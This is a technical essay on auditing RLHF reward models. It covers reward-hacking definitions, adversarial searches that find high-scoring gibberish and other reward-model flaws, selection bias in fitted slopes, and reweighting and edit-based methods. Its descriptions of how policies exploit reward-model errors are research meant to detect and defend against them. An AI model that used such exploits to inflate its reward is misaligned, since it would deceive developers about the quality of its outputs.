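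Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition of reward hacking that makes the reference distribution explicit. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. With r for the proxy and q for the true reward, the two conditions are

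Corr_base(r, q) > 0 and E_π[q] < E_base[q].

In RLHF, the base policy is usually the SFT model. Without the correlation requirement, maximising the opposite of what a developer wants would count as reward hacking, even though nobody would have chosen that reward as a proxy. The base policy's true reward is also the threshold for reward hacking, so a mediocre result that still improves on the base policy does not count.

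In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF, proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy, and true reward fell below its initial level.

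The frozen PARED run meets the second condition if we accept the judge's win rate as a measure of true reward. The evidence on the first condition is indirect and comes from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. Wiliński and colleagues fitted similar classifiers to that model's outputs and used them to select the best of 16 responses. The selected response beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, which suggests a modest positive relation between reward and judged quality on that model's responses.

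The toy example can show how the correlation breaks down. Suppose quality depends only on length L, measured in hundreds of tokens, and equals L − 0.2·L², which peaks at 250 tokens, while reward is exactly L − 0.1·L², which peaks at 500.

| η | Mean length | Slope of reward on length | Mean quality | Correlation of reward and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 tokens | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
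| 1 | 250 tokens | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 350 tokens | 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 400 tokens | 0.20 | 0.73 | −0.79 |

Quality gets worse for most of the path even though the length slope falls throughout, so an auditor who watched only the slope might conclude that the problem was going away. The covariance law applies to quality too, so mean quality rises while its covariance with reward is positive and falls once the covariance is negative. It peaks at η ≈ 1.4, where the mean length is 267 tokens. Quality returns to its SFT level at η = 4, and the policy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking only beyond that point. The correlation between quality and reward on current samples gives an earlier warning than the definition, but measuring it requires fresh judgements of quality at each checkpoint.

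A strong correlation under the base policy does place some limit on the damage. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward minus a regularisation term gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller term. A short derivation shows why. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

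q = ρ·r + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with r under the base policy. Under a new policy, the mean of Z can change, but by no more than the square root of the χ² divergence. This divergence is the average, under the base policy, of (π/π_base − 1)², where π/π_base is the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two policies. It follows that

E_π[q] ≥ ρ·E_π[r] − √(1 − ρ²)·√χ².

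This guarantee weakens quickly. If the proxy is normally distributed and the policy follows the idealised path, a rise of δ standard deviations in mean proxy reward gives χ² = exp(δ²) − 1. With a correlation of 0.9, a rise of one standard deviation guarantees that true reward improves by at least 0.33 standard deviations. After a rise of two, the bound is −1.39, so a substantial loss is possible, although true reward may still have improved because the bound describes the worst case. The KL divergence for the same two policies is only 0.5 and 2, so the loss of the guarantee is hard to detect from KL alone.

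Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the usual KL penalty on actions with a penalty on the χ² divergence between the distributions of situations and actions that the two policies produce. In their experiments, the χ² penalty was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient and often led to higher true reward.

The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on responses that the base policy rarely or never produces, so a correlation or slope measured on SFT outputs gives no assurance about those responses, however large the sample. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a learned reward to correlate with the true reward on the policy that generated its comparison data, provided that it generalises well there. Their usual example is the SFT model, but developers can also train a reward model on comparisons between other models' responses. An auditor would then need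 to check the correlation on SFT outputs separately.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use the reward model's training data as the reference instead of the initial policy. They estimate which next tokens occur in those data and call a response unsupported if it contains a token whose estimated probability is zero. The policy produced more unsupported responses as training proceeded. They paired the policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts and used a stronger reward model, in place of human judgement, to judge which response in each pair was better. The original reward model picked the better response in 75.9 per cent of pairs of supported responses but only 58.1 per cent of pairs of unsupported ones.

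Unfamiliar text may not explain the whole difference. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, after the policy had been optimised against the original reward model's errors, so some of the loss in accuracy could come from selection for those errors. In either case, a length slope on late checkpoints may describe how the reward model extrapolates and have little to do with the preferences in its training data. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise unsupported tokens directly, which lets the policy move far from the SFT model as long as its responses resemble those the reward model was trained on.

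## What does a slope on adversarially generated responses show?

An auditor can find a reward model's errors without waiting for training to expose them, by searching for adversarial responses, which score highly despite their low quality. The auditor can then fit a line to these responses as to any other sample, but the slope describes only what one search returned with one budget. The responses can show that a feature sometimes raises reward without raising quality. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because no policy produces them at a known rate.

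### Different searches find different flaws

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. In one test, a larger reward model stood in for true quality. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scored the response above the SFT average for that prompt while the larger model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. A looser criterion required only that the two models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders.

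| Search | Success on test prompts, loose criterion | Success on test prompts, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to attack the reward model | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary RLHF, run for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

These figures are shares of prompts on which a search succeeded, not shares of a policy's responses. They also depend on how the search is set up. On the training prompts, the full method had a strict success rate of 93 per cent. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16 per cent, and dropping the requirement that the target's score exceed the SFT average reduced it to zero.

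When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, they found a different flaw in each. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. A slope on punctuation estimated from the responses generated to attack the third model is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

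A search can also look for good responses with low rewards. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) ran one search for these and another for bad responses with high rewards. Simpler methods, such as random edits, could find the overrated bad responses but did poorly on the underrated good ones. For their training data, Pathmanathan and Huang searched only around the 5 per cent of comparisons that the reward model already fitted best, and kept only the variants that reversed the original ranking. Their sample therefore depends on which prompts and rewards they selected, as well as on the reward model.

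The choice of sample can change the conclusion. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two reward models, trained with different random seeds, is a sign of low response quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on SFT outputs and −0.70 on adversarial responses. The adversarial responses came from a search for high disagreement, so part of the difference may come from the wider range of disagreement in that sample. An auditor with only the SFT sample would conclude that disagreement is not a useful warning sign, although it is a good one for the responses that this search produces.

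### Keeping only high rewards flattens the slope

A search usually generates many candidates and keeps the ones with the highest reward, which selects the sample on the regression's outcome variable. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, give the example of estimating the effect of education on income from people who earn less than $15,000. Highly educated people enter this sample only if they earn unusually little for their education, so the fitted line is too flat. Keeping only high-reward responses also makes the fitted line too flat, but by excluding low outcomes instead of high ones.

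Suppose that reward is r = F + G, where F and G are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. Over all responses, the slope of reward on F is 1. Now keep only responses whose reward is more than s standard deviations above the mean. Their average reward, in standard deviations, is

h = φ(s) / (1 − Φ(s)),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below s. The selection removes a fraction ψ = h·(h − s) of the variance of reward. Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, use the same factor in their exact formulas for truncated samples.

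To find the slope, write F = r/2 + (F − G)/2. The second part is independent of r and has variance 1/2, so selection on r does not affect it. Among the responses that remain,

Var(r) = 2·(1 − ψ), Cov(F, r) = 1 − ψ, Var(F) = 1 − ψ/2,

and the slope is (1 − ψ)/(1 − ψ/2). For the top 1 per cent, s is 2.33, h is 2.67 and ψ is 0.90, which gives a slope of 0.18.

| Responses kept | Slope of reward on F | Correlation of F and G | Mean of F |
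|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | −0.71 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | −0.82 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.10 | −0.90 | 2.80 |

The harder the auditor searches, the less F seems to matter, although each unit of F always adds exactly one point of reward. A response with a low F reaches the top 1 per cent only if its G is very high, so the two features become negatively correlated among the selected responses. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that it can distort associations in large health studies. In the omitted-feature formula, G is the omitted feature, and selection makes it fall as F rises.

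The last column better indicates what drives the reward. The top 1 per cent of responses have a mean F of 1.88, compared with zero for all responses. If F had no effect on reward and were unrelated to anything that did, selecting for high reward would not change its mean. An auditor who has only the winning responses should therefore compare their average feature values with those of ordinary responses before fitting a line.

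Selection can even reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose that G has a heavy upper tail, so that the probability of exceeding g is proportional to 1/g³ for large g. The average of G above any high value u is then 1.5·u. A response with feature value F passes a high cut-off c only if G exceeds c − F, so the mean reward of the retained responses is

F + 1.5·(c − F) = 1.5·c − 0.5·F.

The slope is −0.5, although F still adds one point per unit. This could happen if a reward model has rare flaws that responses can exploit to get very large rewards. Responses that pass the cut-off without F's help then tend to be the ones that exploit such a flaw.

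The simplest remedy is to record every candidate that the search scores, including the rejected ones. Astronomers rarely have this option because their instruments never register the faintest objects. Mantz (2019), in *Coping with Selection Effects*, simulated 10,000 galaxy clusters and kept the 658 that exceeded a brightness limit. A standard fit of brightness on mass gave too shallow a slope, and recovering the true slope required modeling the missing clusters. An auditor can save the rejected candidates instead of modeling them. Even a full record describes only the candidates from that search, and a search that learns from its earlier results will propose different candidates as it runs.

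### Searching at fixed values of the feature

Winship and Mare note that selecting responses by the feature instead of the reward does not have this effect if the relation is linear. Mantz adds that the variable used for selection must be measured without error, which is easy for length.

This suggests instead fixing F at several values and searching for the highest reward at each. With 100 random draws per value, the highest G averages 2.51, so the highest reward averages F + 2.51. A line through these maxima has the correct slope of 1.

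The budget must be the same at every value of F. With 100 draws at F = 0 and 10,000 at F = 1, the expected maxima are 2.51 and 4.85, so the slope becomes 2.34. The extra 1.34 points come from the additional draws.

Even with equal budgets, a line through the maxima can have a different slope from a line through the averages. If G has a standard deviation of 1 at F = 0 and 1.5 at F = 1, average reward rises by 1 point but the highest of 100 draws rises by 2.25. Both numbers are correct, but the first describes typical responses and the second describes how much the feature helps someone searching for a high score.

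### High rewards for nonsense

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), nonsensical responses outscored careful answers on a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The evaluation used 100 prompts, with eight responses to each. Reference answers written by GPT-5 earned a mean reward of 17.48. Two sets of adversarial responses, all obvious gibberish to a human reader, averaged 33.64 and 43.78. In the first set, 97.6 per cent of responses scored above the reference for their prompt, as did every response in the second. A second reward model also scored both kinds of gibberish above its references on average.

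Random strings of tokens received a low mean reward of −3.42, so the reward model doesn't generally give nonsense high rewards. If an auditor codes nonsensical responses as 1 and reference answers as 0, the slope is the difference in mean reward.

| Nonsensical responses in the sample | Mean reward | Slope on "nonsensical" |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | −3.42 | −20.9 |
| First adversarial set | 33.64 | +16.2 |
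| Second adversarial set | 43.78 | +26.3 |

The reward model and the reference answers are the same in each row, so the change of sign comes only from the kind of nonsense in the sample.

The effect of length is an even clearer reason not to fit a line. Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from the first set at 256-token intervals and scored the truncated versions. The shortest versions had negative mean rewards, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. Mean reward stayed below the reference mean of 17.48 at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens.

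Suppose that the seven shorter versions all score 7 and the full response jumps to 31. The least-squares line through the eight points rises by 2 points per 256 tokens, even though reward is constant across the shorter versions, and it predicts a reward of only 17 for the full response. An auditor who relied on the line would conclude that these responses score slightly below the reference mean even at full length. Without the last point, the slope would be zero and the regression would not reveal the flaw.

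Splitting the sample at the median length, as suggested earlier, would reveal the problem. In the simplified version, the slope is zero in the shorter half and 7.2 points per 256 tokens in the longer half. The split would not show where in the longer half the reward jumps, so an auditor should also plot the reward at each length.

Length alone may not explain the jump. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model responds to these patterns only when the sequence is long enough. But cutting a response also removes the content of its final 256 tokens, which might have earned a high reward in a shorter response too. Length is not sufficient, because the random strings were also 2,048 tokens long.

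### Do flaws matter if the policy never reaches them?

A language model that starts from ordinary SFT outputs is extremely unlikely to write such gibberish, so one could object that these flaws do not affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this objection. It classifies reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in small steps towards higher expected reward.

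Errors are harmful when a bad response receives a reward high enough that training makes the policy produce it more often, and a middling reward can be enough. If the bad response is initially more common than the best one, training may first concentrate on it and then make very slow progress.

Some reward errors are benign. Training generally does not make a response more likely if its incorrect reward is below the policy's initial average reward. An incorrect reward also hardly affects training if the response is very improbable at the start.

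Errors in the reward can also help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. When the mediocre response started out much more common than the best one, the policy got stuck on it if trained on the true rewards. Training with an incorrect reward of −1 for the mediocre response moved the policy directly to the best one.

By this classification, Pathmanathan and Huang's two searches find errors that matter to different degrees for training. Bad responses with high rewards can mislead the policy, but good responses with low rewards mostly can't unless they are the best responses available. Low rewards for good responses matter more when developers use the reward model to filter data, because the filter would discard those responses.

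The claim about improbable responses comes with a bound. Suppose that the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of responses, by at most Δ. Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T, with probabilities differing by at most ε, if the initial probability of that set is no more than

2·ε / (Δ·exp(10·B²·T)),

where B is the largest norm of the feature vectors that describe the responses. The result assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features, up to a normalising constant.

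The bound also limits the objection, because the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is about 5 in 10 million at T = 1 and 2 in 100 billion at T = 2. This is only a sufficient condition, so the policies may stay close for much longer. But it does not guarantee that a flaw out of reach in a short run will stay out of reach in a long one, especially since the policy's responses drift during training.

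The idealised KL-regularised step gives a similar result. A response that starts with a probability of one in a billion and scores 3 points more than every other response makes up half of the policy's output at η = 6.9. If it starts at one in a billion billion, it reaches half at η = 13.8. Real training has to sample a response before it can reinforce it directly, and a run of 100,000 samples has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a one-in-a-billion response. The objection is therefore reasonable for short runs with a strong penalty, but weaker for long runs or searches with large budgets.

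Evidence from Bukharin and colleagues supports both sides. Ordinary RLHF that continued well past its best point met the strict criterion on only about 1 per cent of test prompts. Many of its responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as excessive formatting. But Bukharin and colleagues also added about 1,000 adversarial examples to the reward model's training data, retrained it, and repeated the search. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Adding random responses from other prompts also helped, but training was less stable. The flaws that the search found must therefore have had something in common with those that ordinary training exploits, even if the responses looked different.

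Shang and colleagues also tested whether improbable responses distort the evaluation of reward models. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well several measures of reward-model accuracy predicted the resulting improvement. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor. This is only mild evidence against ignoring such responses, because the weights used the average probability per token, which greatly reduces the gap between likely and unlikely responses. The evaluation data also contained ordinary responses rather than adversarial ones.

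The argument about probability does not apply to outside attackers. Developers also use reward models to filter and rank responses and to moderate text after training, and an attacker can submit text to these systems without sampling it from any policy. Gibberish that no language model would write could still pass a filter that keeps high-scoring text.

### Reporting the worst case

For an adversarial search, an auditor should report the highest reward found at each value of the feature, the quality of the response that received it, and the search budget. To see what a slope would leave out, suppose that rewards in the toy example are normally distributed around the curve L − 0.1·L² with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the auditor draws 1,000 responses at each of three lengths. As before, quality is L − 0.2·L² and averages 1.0 on SFT outputs. The quality gap is how far a response's quality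 falls below that average.

| Length | Average reward | Expected highest reward | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.6 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 500 tokens | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 800 tokens | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

A line through the three maxima has a slope of zero. A line fitted only to responses around 800 tokens would have a slope of −0.6, which might suggest that the reward model penalizes excessive length. The table shows that an 800-token response can earn as much reward as a 200-token one despite being 6 points worse, and that the highest rewards go to responses of below-average quality.

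The highest reward found is a lower bound on the highest reward that exists. Taking a million draws at each length instead of 1,000 would raise the expected maxima by about 0.8 points. A better search method can raise the maximum far more than additional draws can. Zhang and colleagues' random strings had an average best-of-eight reward of −2.33, compared with 44.54 for their second adversarial set. An auditor who finds nothing should report the search method as well as the number of attempts, and should not conclude that the reward model is sound.

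The quality gap also depends on who judges it. For attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron reward model, Bukharin and colleagues report a success rate of 83 per cent with human judges, 71 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 24 per cent with Llama 405B. They note that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too, so an auditor should have people check at least a sample of the highest-scoring responses. The auditor should also budget for computing time as well as the number of responses, since two rounds of adversarial training in their study took 672 GPU-hours, three times as long as conventional RLHF.

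## Can a slope be transferred to other responses, or freed from the choice of sample?

An auditor may need the slope for responses that nobody has scored, such as those of a policy that developers haven't trained yet. If these responses overlap enough with the scored ones, the auditor can estimate the slope by reweighting the scored responses. Alternatively, the auditor can replace the slope with something that depends less on the sample, such as the effect of an edit or a whole curve.

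### Reweighting old responses

Let p be the probability of a response under the sampled distribution P, and q its probability under the target distribution Q. Give each response the weight w = q/p, so that a response three times as common under Q counts three times. For any function g of the response, E_P[w·g] = E_Q[g], provided that P can produce everything that Q can. The auditor then computes the weighted means f̄_w and r̄_w and fits a line by weighted least squares, which gives

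β̂(Q) = Σ w·(f − f̄_w)·(r − r̄_w) / Σ w·(f − f̄_w)².

The method comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). "Covariate shift" means that the explanatory variable has a different distribution in the sample than in the population of interest. When the fitted model has the wrong shape, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the variable's density in the population to its density in the sample. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) illustrates this by fitting a linear model to a quadratic function, as the toy example does. If average reward follows the same straight line under P and Q, the unweighted slope is already correct and the weights only add noise.

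In the toy example, suppose the target policy's responses average 300 tokens, 100 more than SFT outputs, with the same standard deviation of 100. With L in hundreds of tokens, the ratio of the target's normal density to the SFT one is exp(L − 2.5), so a 100-token response gets a weight of 0.22 and a 400-token response gets 4.5. The weighted slope approaches 0.4, the correct value for the target, instead of 0.6.

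Buja and colleagues show that weights like these, which depend only on length, leave the distribution of rewards at each length unchanged. They correct for a change in the distribution of lengths, but not for a change in the conditional mean curve. Suppose again that reward = 0.2·L + 1.0·G, and that detail G rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens in the sample but falls by 0.4 under the target policy. If the sample and the target policy have the same distribution of lengths, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.7, although the target's slope is −0.2.

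Length-only weights can still help explain a change in slope the auditor has already observed. With scores for both sets of responses, the auditor can compute the slope on SFT outputs, on SFT outputs reweighted to the policy's lengths, and on the policy's own outputs. If these slopes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the total fall is 0.5. The change in lengths accounts for 0.2 of that, and changes in average reward among responses of equal length account for the other 0.3.

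### How much overlap does reweighting need?

Reweighting relies on old responses that resemble the new ones, and there may be few. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the usual measure of how much information remains. It equals n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that it is approximately n/E_P[w²], and E_P[w²] is 1 plus the χ² divergence of Q from P. If P and Q are normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by d, E_P[w²] is exp(d²), so the effective sample size is about n·exp(−d²).

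Reweighting loses more precision for a slope than for a simple average, because the responses that contribute most to the error lie beyond the target's mean, where they also have strong leverage on the fitted line. If rewards scatter equally around a straight line at every length, reweighting multiplies the variance of the slope by exp(d²)·(1 + d²), compared with drawing n responses directly from the target.

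| Target mean length (SFT: 200 tokens) | d | Effective share of the sample | Effective share for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 0.5 | 78% | 62% |
| 300 tokens | 1 | 37% | 18% |
| 400 tokens | 2 | 1.8% | 0.37% |
| 500 tokens | 3 | 0.012% | 0.0012% |

With 10,000 SFT outputs, an auditor has the equivalent of about 1,800 target responses for estimating the slope at a mean of 300 tokens, but only 37 at 400 tokens. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that the effective sample size cannot fully describe how well the method performs for a particular quantity.

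The direction of the transfer also matters. At η = 10 in the toy example, lengths have a mean of 400 tokens and a variance of 0.33. Reweighting SFT outputs to match this late policy reduces the effective sample size to 6.8 per cent of the original. Reweighting the late policy's outputs to match the SFT model gives weights with infinite variance, as happens for normal distributions whenever the target's variance is more than twice the sample's. Developers should therefore save SFT outputs, because they cannot reliably recover the SFT slope from a late checkpoint.

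A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that lowering λ makes the estimate more stable but weakens the correction. For a target mean of 400 tokens and unchanged variance, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 1.8 to 37 per cent of n. However, the weighted sample then has a mean length of 300 tokens, so its slope is 0.4 instead of the 0.2 the auditor wanted.

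### Weighting by the probability of the whole response

An auditor who can run both models can correct for every feature at once by weighting each complete response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This weight, w, is the product of the probability ratios of the response's tokens. *VESPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training on responses from an older policy, notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. If the token ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, then E_P[w²] is 1.01^T for responses of T tokens. The effective sample size is then 14 per cent of n at 200 tokens, 0.7 per cent at 500, and about one response in 21,000 at 1,000.

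Some training algorithms, including GSPO, control this variance by taking the T-th root of the product. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that a short response and a much longer one can then get the same weight even if their true weights differ exponentially. For example, if the log ratio averages 0.01 per token, the true weight is 2.7 for 100 tokens and 148 for 500 tokens, but the root is 1.01 for both. The root is a poor choice for estimating a length slope because the strength of the correction depends on length, the feature the auditor is measuring.

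The idealised KL-regularised step is more favourable. Its weights are exp(η·r), up to a constant for each prompt, so they depend only on the reward. If rewards within a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size is n·exp(−η²), or 37 per cent of n at η = 1. An auditor can use these weights to forecast the slope early in training from SFT scores alone. Real training also changes probabilities in ways unrelated to reward, and the forecast misses those effects.

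Weighting by length and a few other measured features is an intermediate option, but even two features can be too many. In the example with opposite trends in detail, suppose that length is normal with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and that detail is normal at each length with a standard deviation of 1. The two policies have the same average detail at the mean length, and their averages differ by 0.9 for every 100 tokens away from it. At D hundred tokens from the mean length, the mean squared weight is exp(0.81·D²), which has an infinite average over this distribution of lengths. Weights based on both length and detail therefore have infinite variance, even though the two policies have the same distribution of length.

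Reweighting sampled responses usually cannot transfer a slope to adversarial ones. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives an inequality under which the effective sample size is at most n·exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. A divergence of 10 leaves at most one effective response per 22,000 sampled, and a divergence of 20 at most one per 485 million. Also, a search that edits text directly does not assign its results the target probabilities needed for the numerator of the weight.

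The effective sample size may not show that the target's typical responses are missing from the sample, because the remaining responses can still have nearly equal weights. A better check is the average weight before any rescaling, which should be close to 1. An average of 0.3 in a large sample suggests that about 70 per cent of the target's probability lies on responses that the sample does not represent. Reweighting works well only for small changes in policy, so an auditor who can draw responses from the target policy would do better to score those.

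### Does editing responses remove the dependence?

If an edit changes only one feature, correlations between features in the sample no longer matter. In practice, a language model that rewrites a response changes other things too. One film review in Reber and colleagues' data began with a vowel, contained many typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, although the corrections may explain some or all of the difference.

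Their method, RATE, adds a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, then compares the two rewrites. Here the second rewrite again began with a vowel, had no typing errors and scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect was zero. Rewriting each of 25,000 reviews twice costs roughly $60.

In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should respond to a review's sentiment but not to its length. They built 11 datasets of more than 9,000 film reviews each. Half the reviews in each dataset were long and half were positive, but the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50 to 100 per cent across the datasets. As the correlation between length and sentiment increased, the naive difference between long and short reviews changed greatly, while RATE stayed near zero. Estimates from a single rewrite were also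 small but became increasingly negative.

The omitted-feature formula explains the naive result. If a share s of positive reviews are long, the naive length effect is 2s − 1 times the difference in score between positive and negative reviews. In the last dataset, this effect equals the whole difference, even if length has no effect of its own.

Reber and colleagues ran a similar test with ArmoRM, a real reward model, and responses from HelpSteer. As they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness grew, while the rewrite estimates stayed much closer to constant.

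These tests are good evidence that RATE resists artificial correlations. They do not show that an average edit effect is the same for every set of responses, because each attribute was present in half the responses in every test. If helpfulness added 1 point to the scores of complex responses and nothing to those of simple ones, its average effect would be 0.5 in all the HelpSteer datasets but 0.9 in a sample where 90 per cent of responses were complex.

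A curved reward has the same consequence. Suppose the toy curve gives the effect of length itself. Adding 100 tokens to a response of L hundred tokens then changes the reward by 0.9 − 0.2·L. The average change is 0.5 points for SFT outputs, 0.1 for responses with a mean length of 400 tokens and −0.7 for those with a mean of 800.

RATE also assumes that the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution whichever way the attribute changes, and that their contribution to the reward does not depend on the attribute. Length may well violate the first assumption, since a model tends to add information when asked to lengthen an answer and remove it when asked to shorten one. The estimated length effect then includes the reward for that information. Both versions in each comparison are also rewrites, which may be tidier than the original responses, so RATE might find no length penalty in a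 reward model that penalises length only in untidy text.

Some edits do not make sense for every response. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the resulting question was whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". An auditor should read a sample of the edits before trusting their average effect.

### Pairs and prompts that control for length

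Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used edited responses both to measure reward models and to retrain them. They started from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of the responses that kept the meaning but changed the length, and others that changed the content but kept a similar length. A comparison counted as length-biased if more than half of the same-meaning versions reversed the reward model's ranking, and 47.4 per cent of 49,861 comparisons met this test.

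This percentage depends on the choice of comparisons. Length effects are easier to find where the longer response won. A reversal also depends on the initial gap between the two rewards. If each extra 100 tokens adds 0.5 points to the reward, shortening the winner by 100 tokens reverses a lead of 0.3 points but not one of 0.8. The same reward model would therefore appear more biased on a dataset of close comparisons.

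Retraining on edited pairs largely removed the reward model's bias towards longer responses. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, the original model scored that response higher 24.9 per cent of the time, and the fully retrained model did so 49.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so this result does not show that the retrained model could identify the better response. Its accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6 per cent.

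The effect on policies was more encouraging. A policy trained with the original reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.0 per cent against a Llama 2 chat model, while one trained with the retrained version had a rate of 37.2 per cent. The second policy's responses were also little more than half as long on average.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, add comparisons between two prompts for the same response. In the formula that Cai and colleagues use, the probability that prompt x₁ suits response y better than prompt x₂ is

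P(x₁ beats x₂ | y) = exp r(x₁, y) / [exp r(x₁, y) + exp r(x₂, y)].

One prompt is the original, and the other adds a length requirement. The prompt with the requirement should win if the response meets it, and the original should win otherwise. The reward model trains on these comparisons together with the ordinary ones.

Because the response is the same on both sides of the comparison, any term that depends only on the response cancels, including a fixed reward per token. These comparisons therefore leave a constant free for each response, just as ordinary comparisons leave one free for each prompt, so they cannot determine the general reward for length by themselves. They may still reduce it indirectly, since the network uses the same parameters for both kinds of comparison and learns to judge length relative to the prompt. Cai and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed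 the baseline and earlier debiasing methods across several model families.

If such training succeeds, a single slope describes the reward model less well than before. The slope should be positive for prompts that ask for long answers and negative for prompts that ask for short ones, so the average slope depends on the proportion of each kind.

### Reporting the whole curve

An auditor can publish the conditional mean curve m instead of a single slope. Anyone who knows the lengths of another policy's responses can then calculate Cov_Q(L, m(L))/Var_Q(L) without scoring those responses. If they have the same curve, this gives the correct slope even when the reward is strongly nonlinear.

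Like length-only weights, the curve does not account for changes in other features. It also needs more data than a line, especially at the ends, and gives no information about lengths outside the sample. Features that interact require a surface instead of a curve, and a surface becomes impractical with more than a few features.

Local regression can estimate the curve. Buja and colleagues suggest a related method that plots slopes instead. They centre a bell-shaped weight function at each decile of the feature, refit the line with these weights, and plot the slopes with bootstrap intervals. In their data on homelessness in Los Angeles, the coefficient on a census tract's minority population was negative where that population was small and positive where it was large.

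Buja and colleagues set the width of the weight function to one standard deviation of the feature. In the toy example, this width gives slopes of 0.73 at the lowest decile of SFT lengths and 0.47 at the highest, whereas the curve's true local slopes there are 0.86 and 0.34. The plot therefore shows the slope falling, but only by half as much as it does. A narrower weight function would reduce this distortion but make the estimates noisier.

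### Using a fixed set of responses

A fixed public set of responses makes reward models easier to compare. Every model scores the same responses, so a difference between two slopes cannot come from different samples. Other auditors can also repeat the measurement and apply it to reward models released years later.

The result still applies only to that set, and the models may rank differently on another. Suppose one reward model follows the toy curve and another adds 0.45 points per 100 tokens at every length. When response lengths are symmetric around a mean of 200 tokens, the slopes are 0.6 and 0.45, so the first model appears more reliant on length. When the mean is 400 tokens, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.45, so the second appears more reliant.

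A public set can also have its own length bias. In the evaluation set that Cai and colleagues first used, the preferred response was the longer one in 59.8 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model that always chose the longer response would be nearly 60 per cent accurate. Their six baseline models scored between 56 and 64 per cent. Replacing each prompt with an unrelated one hardly changed these scores, which suggests that the models relied heavily on properties of the responses alone.

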